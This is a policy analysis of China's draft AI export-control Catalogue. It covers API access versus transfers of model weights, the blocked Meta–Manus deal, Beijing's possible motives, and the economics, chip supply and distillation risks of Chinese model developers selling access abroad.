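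A fixed cap on parameters is probably the best of these options. At four bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes, so a cap at that level would cover models that run on today's phones and most good laptops but exclude workstation-sized ones. The ministries would have to raise the cap periodically. They would also need an exception for small models trained on important data, which a cap on size alone would let through.

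### Access to prohibited technology

The draft leaves unclear whether a company could offer API access to a prohibited model from China. The regulations' definition of technology export suggests that it could, but the ministry's exemption mentions only restricted models. The ban on technology for AI-written malicious code shows why the definition may not be enough to settle this.

Suppose a security company in China sells foreign customers access to a system that produces malware that keeps changing to avoid detection. The system stays on the company's own servers in China, but the customers receive the finished malware. Under the ministry's general principle, that malware is only a product made with a listed technology, so it would be outside the controls.

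The ministries can't want the access exemption to cover a system that writes malware. The spokesperson justified the ban by saying that such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and that non-state actors or malicious entities might get hold of it. An attacker who can order malware through an API has little need for the system itself. Other Chinese laws would presumably stop the sale, but the example suggests that officials will read the exemption narrowly for the prohibited class. The draft's structure also supports that reading, because the exemption is for large models, while the malware technology has its own entry.

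A developer can use filters and usage limits to reduce the risk that a model reveals core data in its answers. For agents, the entry itself is unclear. 玉渊谭天's summary refers to "national" critical information infrastructure, which probably means China's own. If so, an agent that a Chinese company built only to run the power grid in Laos would be restricted, not prohibited, and the company could apply for a licence to install it there. An agent built mainly for China's grid would be prohibited, and it would be unclear whether the Lao operator was allowed to use it remotely.

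The final text could settle this by exempting access to "listed" models instead of "restricted" ones, which would cover both classes. If the ministries want to bar foreigners from using prohibited technology at all, they need to say so explicitly, because the definition in the regulations doesn't clearly prohibit such use.

### API access before the new Catalogue takes effect

Companies must already register when they license listed technology in China for use abroad. Taken literally, that rule could require registration here, because the developer has given the bank's loan officers in Kuala Lumpur permission to use its model.

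The spokesperson's answer on APIs doesn't rule this out, since it was about the period after the new Catalogue takes effect. In a separate answer, the spokesperson listed the registration triggers without mentioning an exception for APIs.

Still, ordinary API access probably doesn't need to be on the register. Companies must register before they export a listed technology, and the draft would not change the regulations that define technology export. If API access will not count as an export under the new Catalogue, it is hard to see why it would count as one now. One could also argue that the bank uses the model in Hangzhou, where it runs, and only reads the answers in Kuala Lumpur.

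The best argument on the other side is the trigger for a change of control, which already goes further than the ordinary definition.

The strict reading would have awkward results, however. The duty to register took effect immediately and covers exports already under way, as Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed in comments summarised by China Money Network. Every developer with a restricted model and foreign API customers would therefore have had to register on 16 October. Developers must enter the recipient and value of the export on the form, but a popular API can gain new customers every minute. The ministries would surely have designed a different form if they had wanted to record every customer.

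玉渊谭天 reported that the registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax covered open-source releases and "overseas licensed use", which is close to the wording of the trigger, but did not specify whether that included API customers.

A bank that relies on a model through an API may demand a contract clause that gives it a copy of the weights if the developer goes bankrupt. That clause licenses the model itself for use abroad, even if the bank never invokes it, so the developer should register the contract. For an ordinary API service, a cautious developer could ask the ministries whether they want a single registration for the whole service. The spokesperson invited companies to consult the ministries about problems with registration, and a published reply to one developer would answer the question for all developers.

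### Foreign staff, subsidiaries and remote access

Suppose a French engineer joins the developer's office in Hangzhou and reads its training code. A foreigner has now learned restricted technology, but the technology is still in China. The regulations behind the Catalogue deal with moves from inside China to outside it, so hiring her is probably not an export. (The separate dual-use regime also covers supply to foreigners, so the answer could be different for technology on its lists.)

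If the engineer later goes home to Paris and joins a competitor, she takes some know-how with her. An employee changing jobs does not fit easily into trade, investment or cooperation, the three routes that the regulations name. Han Kun's warning about relocating a research team gives a more useful test, which is that the risk arises when a foreign company actually obtains, uses or controls algorithms, training frameworks or technical documents developed in China. Training code on her laptop would easily fall into that category, but it is hard to put her general skill there.

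A developer would probably need a licence to send training code to its subsidiary in Singapore, which is legally a foreign company even if it is part of the same business. The ministry's answer on overseas clouds suggests that the controls still apply when a technology stays within the group, since a developer needs a licence even to put a restricted model on its own servers abroad. It's less clear whether a subsidiary's servers still count as the developer's "own" cloud if a local partner holds 49% of the shares.

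Remote access is harder to classify, because an engineer at the Singapore subsidiary can log in to the servers in Hangzhou and use them in different ways. If she sends the model questions, she is in the same position as an API customer. If she downloads the weights, she exports them. The draft leaves unclear whether she also exports technology if she reads the training code on her screen, changes a few lines and starts a new training run without saving any files in Singapore.

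The code is still in Hangzhou, but she now knows how it works. Han Kun observed that Chinese regulators had been focusing less on whether files physically leave the country and more on whether technical ability does. Under that approach, letting her read the training code could well be an export, but letting her test the model would not be. The ministry's test is compatible with this approach because it refers to technology, not files.

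Han Kun advises companies to decide early which of their Chinese and foreign entities will handle research, training, deployment and operations, and to have the foreign ones develop their applications independently. For the Hangzhou developer, this could mean letting staff in Singapore query and test the model but not open the training code or copy the weights. The developer should also log who opened what, because it may have to show officials that someone who logged in remotely only queried the model.

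## Why did Beijing control transfers and leave access open?

In the summer of 2026, about three months before the ministries published the draft, Chinese officials were discussing tighter limits than they eventually proposed. They were also making Meta undo its purchase of a Chinese-founded AI company, and that case explains much of what the draft would control.

### What officials discussed in July

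On 7 July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent the past month meeting leading technology companies about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The full report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) attended the meetings, as did officials from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency.

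Two of the people said the talks covered both closed models and more open ones. Foreigners can normally use a closed model only through a service such as an app or an API, so limits on closed models would presumably have restricted those services. One person said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Officials had not settled the scope of the limits, which two people said might apply only to future models.

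Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was asking companies how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and leading start-ups. The ideas included limiting the transfer of key training data abroad and foreigners' downloads of model weights. Officials also asked about preventing foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, from producing advanced chips that Chinese companies had designed. The measures could go into the next revision of the Catalogue, according to Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026). Reuters could not verify the FT's report.

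Some coverage also mentioned a three-tier scheme. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools, while more advanced technologies would need a security review. They could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or would have to limit them to use in China.

Chinese legal experts, not the commerce ministry, proposed this scheme at a roundtable in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Reuters presented it only as a hint of what the restrictions might look like. The Gradient Flow newsletter article *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* also calls it an unofficial proposal, but advises businesses that depend on a Chinese open model to have a backup provider.

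### How the October draft compares

| Option reported in July | Closest measure in October | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit foreign access to the most advanced models | API, app, website and SaaS access to restricted models is outside the controls | Dropped |
| Limit foreign downloads of weights | Automatic licence for new open-source releases; public models excluded | Softened |
| Limit transfers of key training data | Controls on models trained on core or important data | Replaced |
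| Stop foreign factories from making advanced chips from Chinese designs | Licence to export the designs, but an automatic one for manufacturing abroad | Softened |
| Limit foreign purchases of agent companies | Controls on high-performance agents; registration when a foreign party takes control of listed technology | Partly kept |
| Create a national security offence for leaks and theft | None | Not in the draft |
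| Restrict who may fund AI start-ups | None | Not in the draft |

The last two ideas would not fit in a list of technologies, so their absence doesn't mean officials abandoned the ideas. Officials could still pursue either one through other rules.

The draft also has three levels of control (automatic licences, ordinary licences and bans), but it treats the most capable models differently from the legal experts' scheme, which would have kept the most sensitive ones in China. Under the draft, a general model's size or ranking can put it in the restricted class but can't lead to a ban. A developer that wants to publish such a model's weights gets an automatic licence, which is close to the simple filing the experts proposed for basic tools.

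It is unclear whether the companies talked the ministry out of the stricter options. The ministry says that it listened to the main companies, and they had obvious reasons to object. But the July reports rely on unnamed people for their accounts of closed meetings, and officials may have raised some options only to see how companies would react. No published version of the draft from that period shows whether the ministry ever planned to restrict API access.

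Restricting access would also have had a diplomatic downside. Semafor, a news site, pointed out that it could undermine Beijing's efforts to promote its open models as a development tool for lower-income countries.

### The Manus case

Manus is a general-purpose AI agent. The team behind Monica.im, a product of Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, launched it in March 2025, according to TechNode (2026), a news site on Chinese technology. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, according to 荣. It also cut its workforce in China and focused on customers abroad. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, describes this as a common pattern among Chinese start-ups, which move abroad to raise foreign capital and face looser rules on exports, data and investment.

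On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook, in a deal worth more than $2 billion. According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, the deal formally took place outside China because the buyer was incorporated in Delaware and Manus's public-facing company was Singaporean.

China's commerce ministry nevertheless announced on 8 January that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On 27 April, the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026).

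O'Melveny's law firm note *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the deal had closed in December and that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, though some reports describe the purchase as only proposed. The later separation fits O'Melveny's account. On 11 August, Manus said it would become independent again and delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus's founders were running it as an independent company by early September.

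The NDRC issued a one-line statement that did not explain its decision. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported only that the deal had "apparently" raised concerns about technology transfer. Zhou, an experienced lawyer, infers several reasons, including the loss of agent technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival. Officials also probably saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. These inferences are plausible, but the government has not confirmed them.

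The Catalogue was not well suited to this case. It had no entry for AI agents when Manus moved. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, pointed to the existing AI entries, but Manus's value reportedly lay elsewhere, in its algorithms, system architecture and way of coordinating several models. Chinese authorities investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to The Straits Times. But the April order relied on the rules for foreign investment, which apply to "key technologies" whether or not the Catalogue lists them.

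Undoing a purchase is also a poor way to protect technology. Meta had owned Manus for almost four months when the order came. It could give up the company and delete files, but its engineers would still know what they had learned about how the agent worked. To prevent that kind of loss, officials needed to know about the transfer before it happened.

### How the new rules would apply to a similar deal

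Suppose another Beijing company builds an agent that meets the draft's performance tests, transfers the code and all rights in it to a Singaporean company, and later sells that company to an American buyer.

The company would already have to register the first step, because it is transferring ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad. Once the revised Catalogue takes effect, the company would need a licence, and officials could refuse the transfer before an American buyer was involved.

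The change-of-control trigger would cover an American buyer's takeover of the Beijing company or its parent. But it applies to technology in China, so it would not clearly cover the sale of a Singaporean company that already owned everything.

The draft could leave a loophole. The ministry has said that companies may get automatic licences to deploy restricted AI technology on their own clouds abroad. A company could use such a licence to put its agent on its own servers in Singapore, then sell the business that runs them to a foreign buyer. The buyer would end up with an agent that had left China under the easier procedure. The ministries could prevent this by requiring the company to seek approval again before any sale.

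China's new rules on outbound investment may also help. The cabinet issued them on 1 June 2026 as Order No. 837, and they took effect on 1 July. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they link the supervision of foreign investments to the rules on technology exports and data, and the penalties include forced divestiture.

Article 15 provides for a security review of outbound investments that affect or may affect national security. The law firm Freshfields points out that the review covers later transfers and disposals of assets as well as the original investment. So if the Beijing company set up its Singaporean subsidiary as an outbound investment, officials could review the subsidiary's sale to the American buyer.

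Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, explains that the regulation also prevents companies from using an outbound investment to legitimise sending controlled technology or data abroad without the necessary approval. It adds that the scope, procedure and thresholds of the security review still depend on further rules.

荣 describes the outbound investment rules as controlling what companies do with their people and shares, while the Catalogue sets out which technologies matter. The two would work better together, because officials reviewing a deal could use the Catalogue to identify sensitive technology and the investment rules to act on sales that the Catalogue might miss.

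None of this requires China to stop foreigners from using an agent. The April order concerned the ownership of Manus, and the one-line statement did not require the company to stop serving foreign customers. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) argued at the time that the decision did not ban AI companies from going abroad. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* similarly argues that under the outbound rules, Beijing still encourages companies to expand abroad but pays more attention to national security when they do.

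### Official and suspected motives

In a Q&A published by 央视新闻, the ministry's spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, region or entity. The official reasons were that companies and governments are using the listed technologies in more and more sensitive fields, and that other major economies have their own export controls. The spokesperson said China wanted to prevent technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly, while protecting normal international exchange and cooperation. For AI, the stated aims also include preventing misuse and keeping the technology under human control.

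Officials could approve a sale to Malaysia and refuse the same sale to the United States, even though none of the reported AI entries singles out a country, because they would see the buyer and destination before deciding on an ordinary licence. The summer talks also suggest that some buyers worried officials more than others, since the Financial Times described efforts to stop acquisitions by the West.

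The best-documented unofficial motive is keeping start-ups and their technology Chinese. The Manus order is public, and according to the Financial Times, people involved in the summer talks said possible limits on buying agent companies were mainly meant to close the loophole Beijing thought had allowed the Manus deal. The ministry's Q&A doesn't mention Manus, but the timing and the registration trigger fit this account.

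Keeping talent in China is a related motive, though the evidence comes from other measures. In May, Bloomberg reported that people doing strategically important AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters relayed the report in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but could not verify it. The draft does not restrict travel, but in both cases officials would be trying to stop know-how from leaving China.

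Rivalry with Washington probably matters too. Two of the people behind the July report said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, against Chinese interests. Their account is good evidence that officials saw advanced AI as a security issue. But it doesn't explain the draft very well, because controlling Chinese exports would not stop Washington from using an American model to attack Chinese software.

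Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) infers that Beijing had seen Washington work with AI companies to control the release of dangerous tools, and wanted a similar power. The proposed licences would give Beijing some of that power over transfers, but not over foreign access to models that stay in China.

There is less evidence that China wants the controls as a bargaining chip. 荣 argues that a control list gives China leverage and a clear bottom line in international talks on AI governance, but cites no official who said so. According to AsiaOne, China and the United States agreed in September to set up a dialogue on advanced AI, where the list could be useful. But the ministries would have had other good reasons to write the list.

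Protecting companies' growth abroad is partly an official aim. In the Q&A, the spokesperson said the government had consistently supported mutually beneficial business abroad and had considered the industry's needs. AsiaOne reported that the access exemption could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding internationally, but this likely effect doesn't establish that the ministry exempted access for that reason.

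### Does controlling transfers prevent misuse?

Misuse is a good reason to control dangerous AI, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving access open, because people can also misuse a model through an API. Suppose the Hangzhou developer's model is very good at finding flaws in banking software. A criminal in another country opens an API account, uploads parts of a bank's mobile app and asks the model to find flaws. The weights never leave Hangzhou, but the criminal still learns of a flaw they could use to rob the bank's customers.

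The draft's separate entry on AI-assisted vulnerability hunting doesn't clearly solve this problem, because the flaws found this way would count only as products of the technology, as would malware sold from a server in China.

A provider keeps some control over a model it runs itself. It can record requests, refuse dangerous ones and close suspicious accounts. If it discovers a new kind of attack, it can change its filters for every customer at once. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on China's open models, points out that someone who has the weights can avoid these measures by running the model outside the developer's app or API.

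Suppose the criminal needs 2,000 requests to find a usable flaw, and each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting the provider, independently of the others. The chance that the criminal finishes without being noticed is:

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135, or about 14%

The provider would notice the criminal about 86% of the time and could close the account. If the criminal ran the model on a private computer, the provider would see none of the requests.

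These numbers are invented, and they assume that closing the account stops the criminal. If opening a new one takes five minutes and a stolen credit card, the criminal can carry on. On average, the provider would detect two of the 2,000 requests, so the criminal would need about three accounts. To do better, the provider has to recognise the same person behind different accounts or check customers' identities before letting them use the model's most dangerous abilities.

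A provider might also notice a criminal's requests only after the model has written malware or described a software flaw, and closing the account can't take that back. Monitoring therefore works better against long campaigns than against someone who needs only one good answer.

The same control is useful to governments. If Chinese officials later decide that a model is too dangerous for foreigners, they can order the developer to stop offering it to them. Washington imposed similar restrictions in June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the affected models off for everyone. It could not have done that if customers had been running the weights on their own machines.

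This is a good argument for treating API access more leniently than a transfer of weights, but a weaker one for exempting access entirely, because the exemption in the ministry's Q&A doesn't depend on monitoring. A developer that keeps no records and ignores complaints would be just as exempt as one that checks every customer. If the main purpose were to prevent misuse, the ministries could require basic safeguards for foreign access to restricted models without banning it.

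The automatic licence for open-source releases is even harder to justify on these grounds, because nobody can recall published weights either.

The Manus case better explains why Beijing chose to control transfers and leave access open. Officials mainly worried about losing a company and its know-how to an American rival have less to fear from a public release, because the developer keeps its staff. The aim of preventing misuse better explains the proposed ban on exporting technology for AI-written malware. It probably had less influence on the decision to treat transfers and access differently.

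## Does the draft favour keeping technology in China and selling access abroad?

The draft does favour this for models whose weights the developer keeps secret, because the developer needs a licence to transfer such a model but doesn't need permission to sell access to it. But the draft also makes it easy to publish weights, and a good deal of foreign spending on Chinese models goes to foreign companies that run published weights on their own machines.

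Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a Beijing-based managing director at the consultancy Ankura, told Reuters that Beijing would rather keep research and intellectual property in China and sell foreigners access and operations, according to EconoTimes.

Some Chinese commentators agree at least that the draft favours keeping technology in China. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that regular updates to the Catalogue help prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. The state press has also promoted selling access abroad. In July, Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) used the slogan "token going global" for selling the use of Chinese models abroad, and described Saudi government agencies making detailed enquiries at MiniMax's exhibition stand.

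An unnamed solar executive gave Global Times a different account, in which China opens up mature technologies and guards advanced ones. That account fits the ministry's promise to remove outdated entries, but it doesn't explain why a developer could sell API access to its newest model without seeking approval.

The main opposing reading predates the draft. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, argued that China had gone "all in" on open release because wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. On this view, keeping the weights at home would damage China's strategy. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicted two weeks before the draft that the best models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The draft doesn't support this prediction so far, but if it comes true, Montufar-Helu's reading will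 describe Chinese policy much better than it does now.

As a business strategy, keeping the technology and selling access works only if transfers cost more than access, foreigners will buy access, Chinese companies have the chips to provide it, and customers can't learn too much from using the models.

### Do the rules make a transfer costlier than access?

For private deals, the draft clearly favours selling access over transferring the technology. A developer that installs a restricted, unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers faces two official reviews and a wait of perhaps four months, while a customer using an API can start the same day.

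The automatic licence for a company's own overseas cloud is compatible with this reading, because the company still holds the weights after they leave China and sells access to the model. This is presumably what Montufar-Helu meant by "operations".

The automatic licence for open-source releases is incompatible with a policy of keeping technology in China and selling access abroad. A developer that publishes its weights gives the technology to everyone, and the draft makes publishing nearly as easy as selling API access. The draft instead discourages the private sale of technology to a particular foreign buyer, which is a narrower policy than keeping technology in China.

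At least one leading company, Z.ai, was already moving away from installing models on customers' own systems. Installations brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the share was 13.5%, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article on a study by the research group Epoch AI. The company explained that the costs of delivery and maintenance don't fall much as such a business grows. It made the change even though installations had a gross margin of about 49% in 2025 and its API business reached only 24.6% in the first half of 2026. The installation customers included government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. The company's reasoning should apply even more strongly to customers abroad, who are further from its engineers.

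### Will foreign customers buy access?

Foreign customers are using Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, Chinese models had led weekly use for 31 weeks by late November and held seven of the top ten places, according to *国产大模型出海* (潮芯, 2026). Price is a large part of the reason. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, compared with $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026).

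But OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. 刘 (2026), in *AI调用量连续20周超美国，中国大模型靠什么抢市场？*, points out that its figures leave out developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. Spending data from Ramp, a business payments company, show a smaller shift. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, 6.1% of Ramp's American customers that pay for AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

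Chinese companies are further behind in revenue. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) lists the research firm Rhodium Group's September estimates of annualised revenue for six Chinese companies. Epoch AI's estimates, in 张's article, are nearly the same except for DeepSeek.

| Company | Annualised revenue, all countries | Evidence on overseas sales |
|---|---|---|
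| ByteDance | $4 billion | No separate figure |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | No separate figure |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | No separate figure |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | Strong growth, but no amount |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 60.8% of first-half revenue |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion (Rhodium) or about $1 billion (Epoch AI) | No separate figure |

The six together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI ($40 billion) and Anthropic ($65 billion). The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of models as a service, so they leave out some of those companies' other AI income.

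Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the revenue earned over the past year. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) reports from MiniMax's results that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $116.6 million, or about $19 million a month. To reach an annualised $800 million by August, MiniMax needed to sell about $67 million in a month.

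MiniMax's overseas share comes to about $71 million for the half-year. Some of that comes from consumer products, such as its companion app Talkie, rather than from businesses calling a model through an API. For Moonshot, a broker's note summarised in 中财网's *国产大模型海外认可飙升* (2026) reported that paying users abroad and API revenue had both grown by 400% by mid-June, when annualised revenue passed $300 million. Without starting amounts, those growth rates are little help in judging the size of the business.

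Three days before the ministries published the draft, 程程 (2026) reported for the business news outlet Yicai, in *中国大模型海外收入跟不上调用量增长，有望破解？*, that Chinese models' overseas revenue was not keeping up with their overseas use. 程程 attributed the gap to pricing, the way companies distribute their models, and the open business model.

According to 李, a survey by the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that open models' share of the tokens businesses use rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. On those figures, a token from a closed model used to bring in about twice as much money as one from an open model, and now brings in more than five times as much. Chinese models receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open models, but the total is small.

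Much of even that money never reaches the developer. Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August and published the weights at the same time. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling the model. By 15 September there were 26, and eight charged less than Z.ai. In those 20 days, 张 reports, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on the site fell from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model grew by 17%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models.

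Some of the money from Chinese open models goes to Fireworks AI, an American company. An investor told 程程 that its main business is deploying these models for leading companies, and that its annualised revenue has passed $1 billion. That is about as much as Moonshot earns in total.

So foreign customers will pay for Chinese models, but many prefer to pay someone other than the developer to run them. One reason is data compliance, which Gu Zhaoqin, a Shanghai lawyer, told 程程 has become a major bottleneck for Chinese AI companies abroad. A customer can send its questions to servers in China, put both the model and the data outside China, or keep its documents at home and send only part of the work to a remote model. Gu thinks all of these involve some movement of data across borders, but the first, which the draft treats most leniently, is the worst for a bank with confidential loan files.

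In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government systems. Banning an app that sends data to China does not usually stop a local company from running the same model in its own country. Airbnb, for example, told CNBC that it makes limited use of Chinese open-weight models and only through certified providers in the United States, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*.

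Other customers want a model of their own, so a discount on API access won't satisfy them. Harvey, an American legal software company, released one in August, built by training Kimi K3 further, and Genspark did the same with MiniMax's M3 for making presentations. 王智远 (2026), in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, quotes the head of technology at Thomson Reuters comparing using someone else's model to renting a house, since the tenant never builds up an asset.

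Developers have done better on price. 李 reports that Z.ai raised its API prices three times in 2026, MiniMax doubled its prices and Moonshot charged more than three times as much for Kimi K3 as for its predecessor. Use of Z.ai's platform still grew more than 40-fold between January and the end of August. Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua University warned that developers don't yet have pricing power, because customers may leave once computing is less scarce and they have more choice.

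### A licence fee or a meter?

A rough calculation shows which developers would lose most from being steered towards selling access. Suppose a developer can either license its weights to a customer for a one-off fee of $5 million or charge $15 per million output tokens, the July price of Kimi K3. The calculation ignores charges for input tokens and assumes prices stay the same.

The licence has a gross margin of 49%, like Z.ai's installations in 2025, so it earns $2.45 million after costs. For the API, take 25% as a low margin, close to Z.ai's, and 70% as a high one, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for DeepSeek's V4 models. The time the API takes to earn as much as the licence is:

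years = $2.45 million ÷ (yearly API revenue × margin)

| Customer | Output tokens a month | API revenue a year | Time to match the licence, 25% margin | Time to match the licence, 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank in Kuala Lumpur | 7.5 million | $1,350 | More than 7,000 years | About 2,600 years |
| Mid-sized software company | 5 billion | $900,000 | About 11 years | About 4 years |
| Large coding company | 50 billion | $9 million | About 13 months | About 5 months |

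The bank's row assumes 10,000 loan assessments a month, each about 750 tokens long, which would cost $113 a month through the API. No bank would pay $5 million to avoid that bill, but a bank might pay $100,000 to keep its customers' files in its own building. That is more than the developer would make from the bank's API use in a century at the lower margin. A licence lets the developer charge for control and privacy, while metered API access brings in almost nothing from customers who care about privacy but have little traffic.

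Selling the weights to the large coding company, by contrast, would be a mistake if the developer could keep the company as an API customer for two years. But a company with a bill of $9 million a year has the best reason to run the model itself or find a cheaper host.

As a third option, developers can now publish the weights and charge the companies that host them. Dina (2026) reported in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that the investment bank Goldman Sachs raised this possibility in July. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3 under a licence that requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a commercial agreement. According to 张, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from the model. 潮芯 reports that Kimi K3 joined Amazon's model marketplace in September on revenue-sharing terms, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3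 followed in October. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, adds that the American cloud company DigitalOcean also has an agreement with Moonshot and that Alibaba was preparing similar terms for Qwen3.8-Max.

If the large coding company spent its $9 million with a foreign host, a 30% share would give the developer $2.7 million with hardly any costs. If the developer served the same customer itself at a 25% margin, it would earn $2.25 million. A developer with thin margins would therefore earn more by letting a foreign company run the model, though one with DeepSeek's margins would not.

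These deals may not last. It is uncertain whether anyone can own copyright in weights, and without it a developer would find it harder to make a host pay. Hosts may also negotiate well below 30%. But these deals are the fastest way for a Chinese company to reach foreign customers through their existing cloud contracts, and they put the technology abroad. The draft gives such a developer an incentive to publish its weights, since only a private transfer to the host would need an ordinary licence.

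### Do Chinese companies have enough chips?

A company that sells access has to run the model for every customer, and several Chinese companies don't have enough chips to do this. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it stopped accepting new users because it had reached its computing limits, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). AI Proem's *Part II*, a newsletter article on the business of Chinese models, argues that the capacity to answer requests limits revenue. It also repeats an off-the-record explanation that ByteDance had not opened its API because internal demand was already overloading its machines. This explanation is hearsay, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

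Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* surveyed 13 listed Chinese companies and projected that they would spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about double the previous year's spending, but only around 17% of the $800 billion projected for American data centres. Shortages of chips and money have held Chinese spending back. Money is short because AI revenue falls far below planned spending.

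The chip shortage affects some companies more than others. Alibaba can make its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, while Tencent cut its spending in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Supplies have improved this year. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC is producing more chips, and Nvidia began shipping its H200 chips to China in August.

Chinese-made chips won't close the gap quickly. Wing, an American venture capital firm, estimates in *China's Open-Weight Takeover* that shortages of high-speed memory limit Huawei to between 250,000 and 300,000 of its main AI processors this year. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies and concluded that the companies still depend on Nvidia. The US rule on remote access that Kurland describes may also make it harder to rent chips abroad.

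Fortune (2026) reports that power costs less in China than in much of the United States, and that Chinese companies find it easier to add data centres. But cheap power is only useful to a company that has chips.

A developer also has to divide its computing between serving customers and training its next model. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing for training, according to 张, leaving less than 30% for serving users. Publishing the weights reduces this conflict because the companies that host the model supply the chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, made this argument about Moonshot in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. He said a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still extend its influence through wide adoption, while continuing to sell its own API and subscriptions.

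The chip shortage therefore makes selling access from China practical for Alibaba and perhaps ByteDance, but much harder for start-ups. If the ministries kept the strongest models at home and let companies sell only access, those with the fewest chips would have to serve customers worldwide from their limited supply.

### Does selling access keep the know-how at home?

Customers who use a model through an API can't see its weights, but they can learn from its answers by distillation. A rival sends a strong model (the teacher) a large number of questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to give similar ones. In the simplest version, the rival adjusts the student to reduce this number:

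loss = −average of log p

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. If the student gives one of these tokens a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

Someone who has a model's weights can distil it more efficiently. Suppose the teacher model assesses a loan application and gives a 60% probability to "approve", 35% to "refer" and 5% to "reject". Someone with the weights can train the student model on all three probabilities, so it learns that the case was close. An API customer usually sees only the word "approve", so their student model needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

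Examples are cheap to buy, however. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions produced with its R1 model. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of competition mathematics problems in one test, against 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek trained a model of the same size by trial and error instead of on R1's examples, it solved only 47%. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, 800,000 of them would cost a rival $60,000 at Kimi K3's price.

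DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, so it could see all of the model's reasoning. Many companies now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and a student that sees only final answers learns less. Distillation also copies only what the rival asks about, and the student picks up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Most importantly, the answers don't reveal how the developer chose its training data, kept a cluster of thousands of chips running or decided what to try next, so a rival can get a good copy of the current model without learning how to build the next one.

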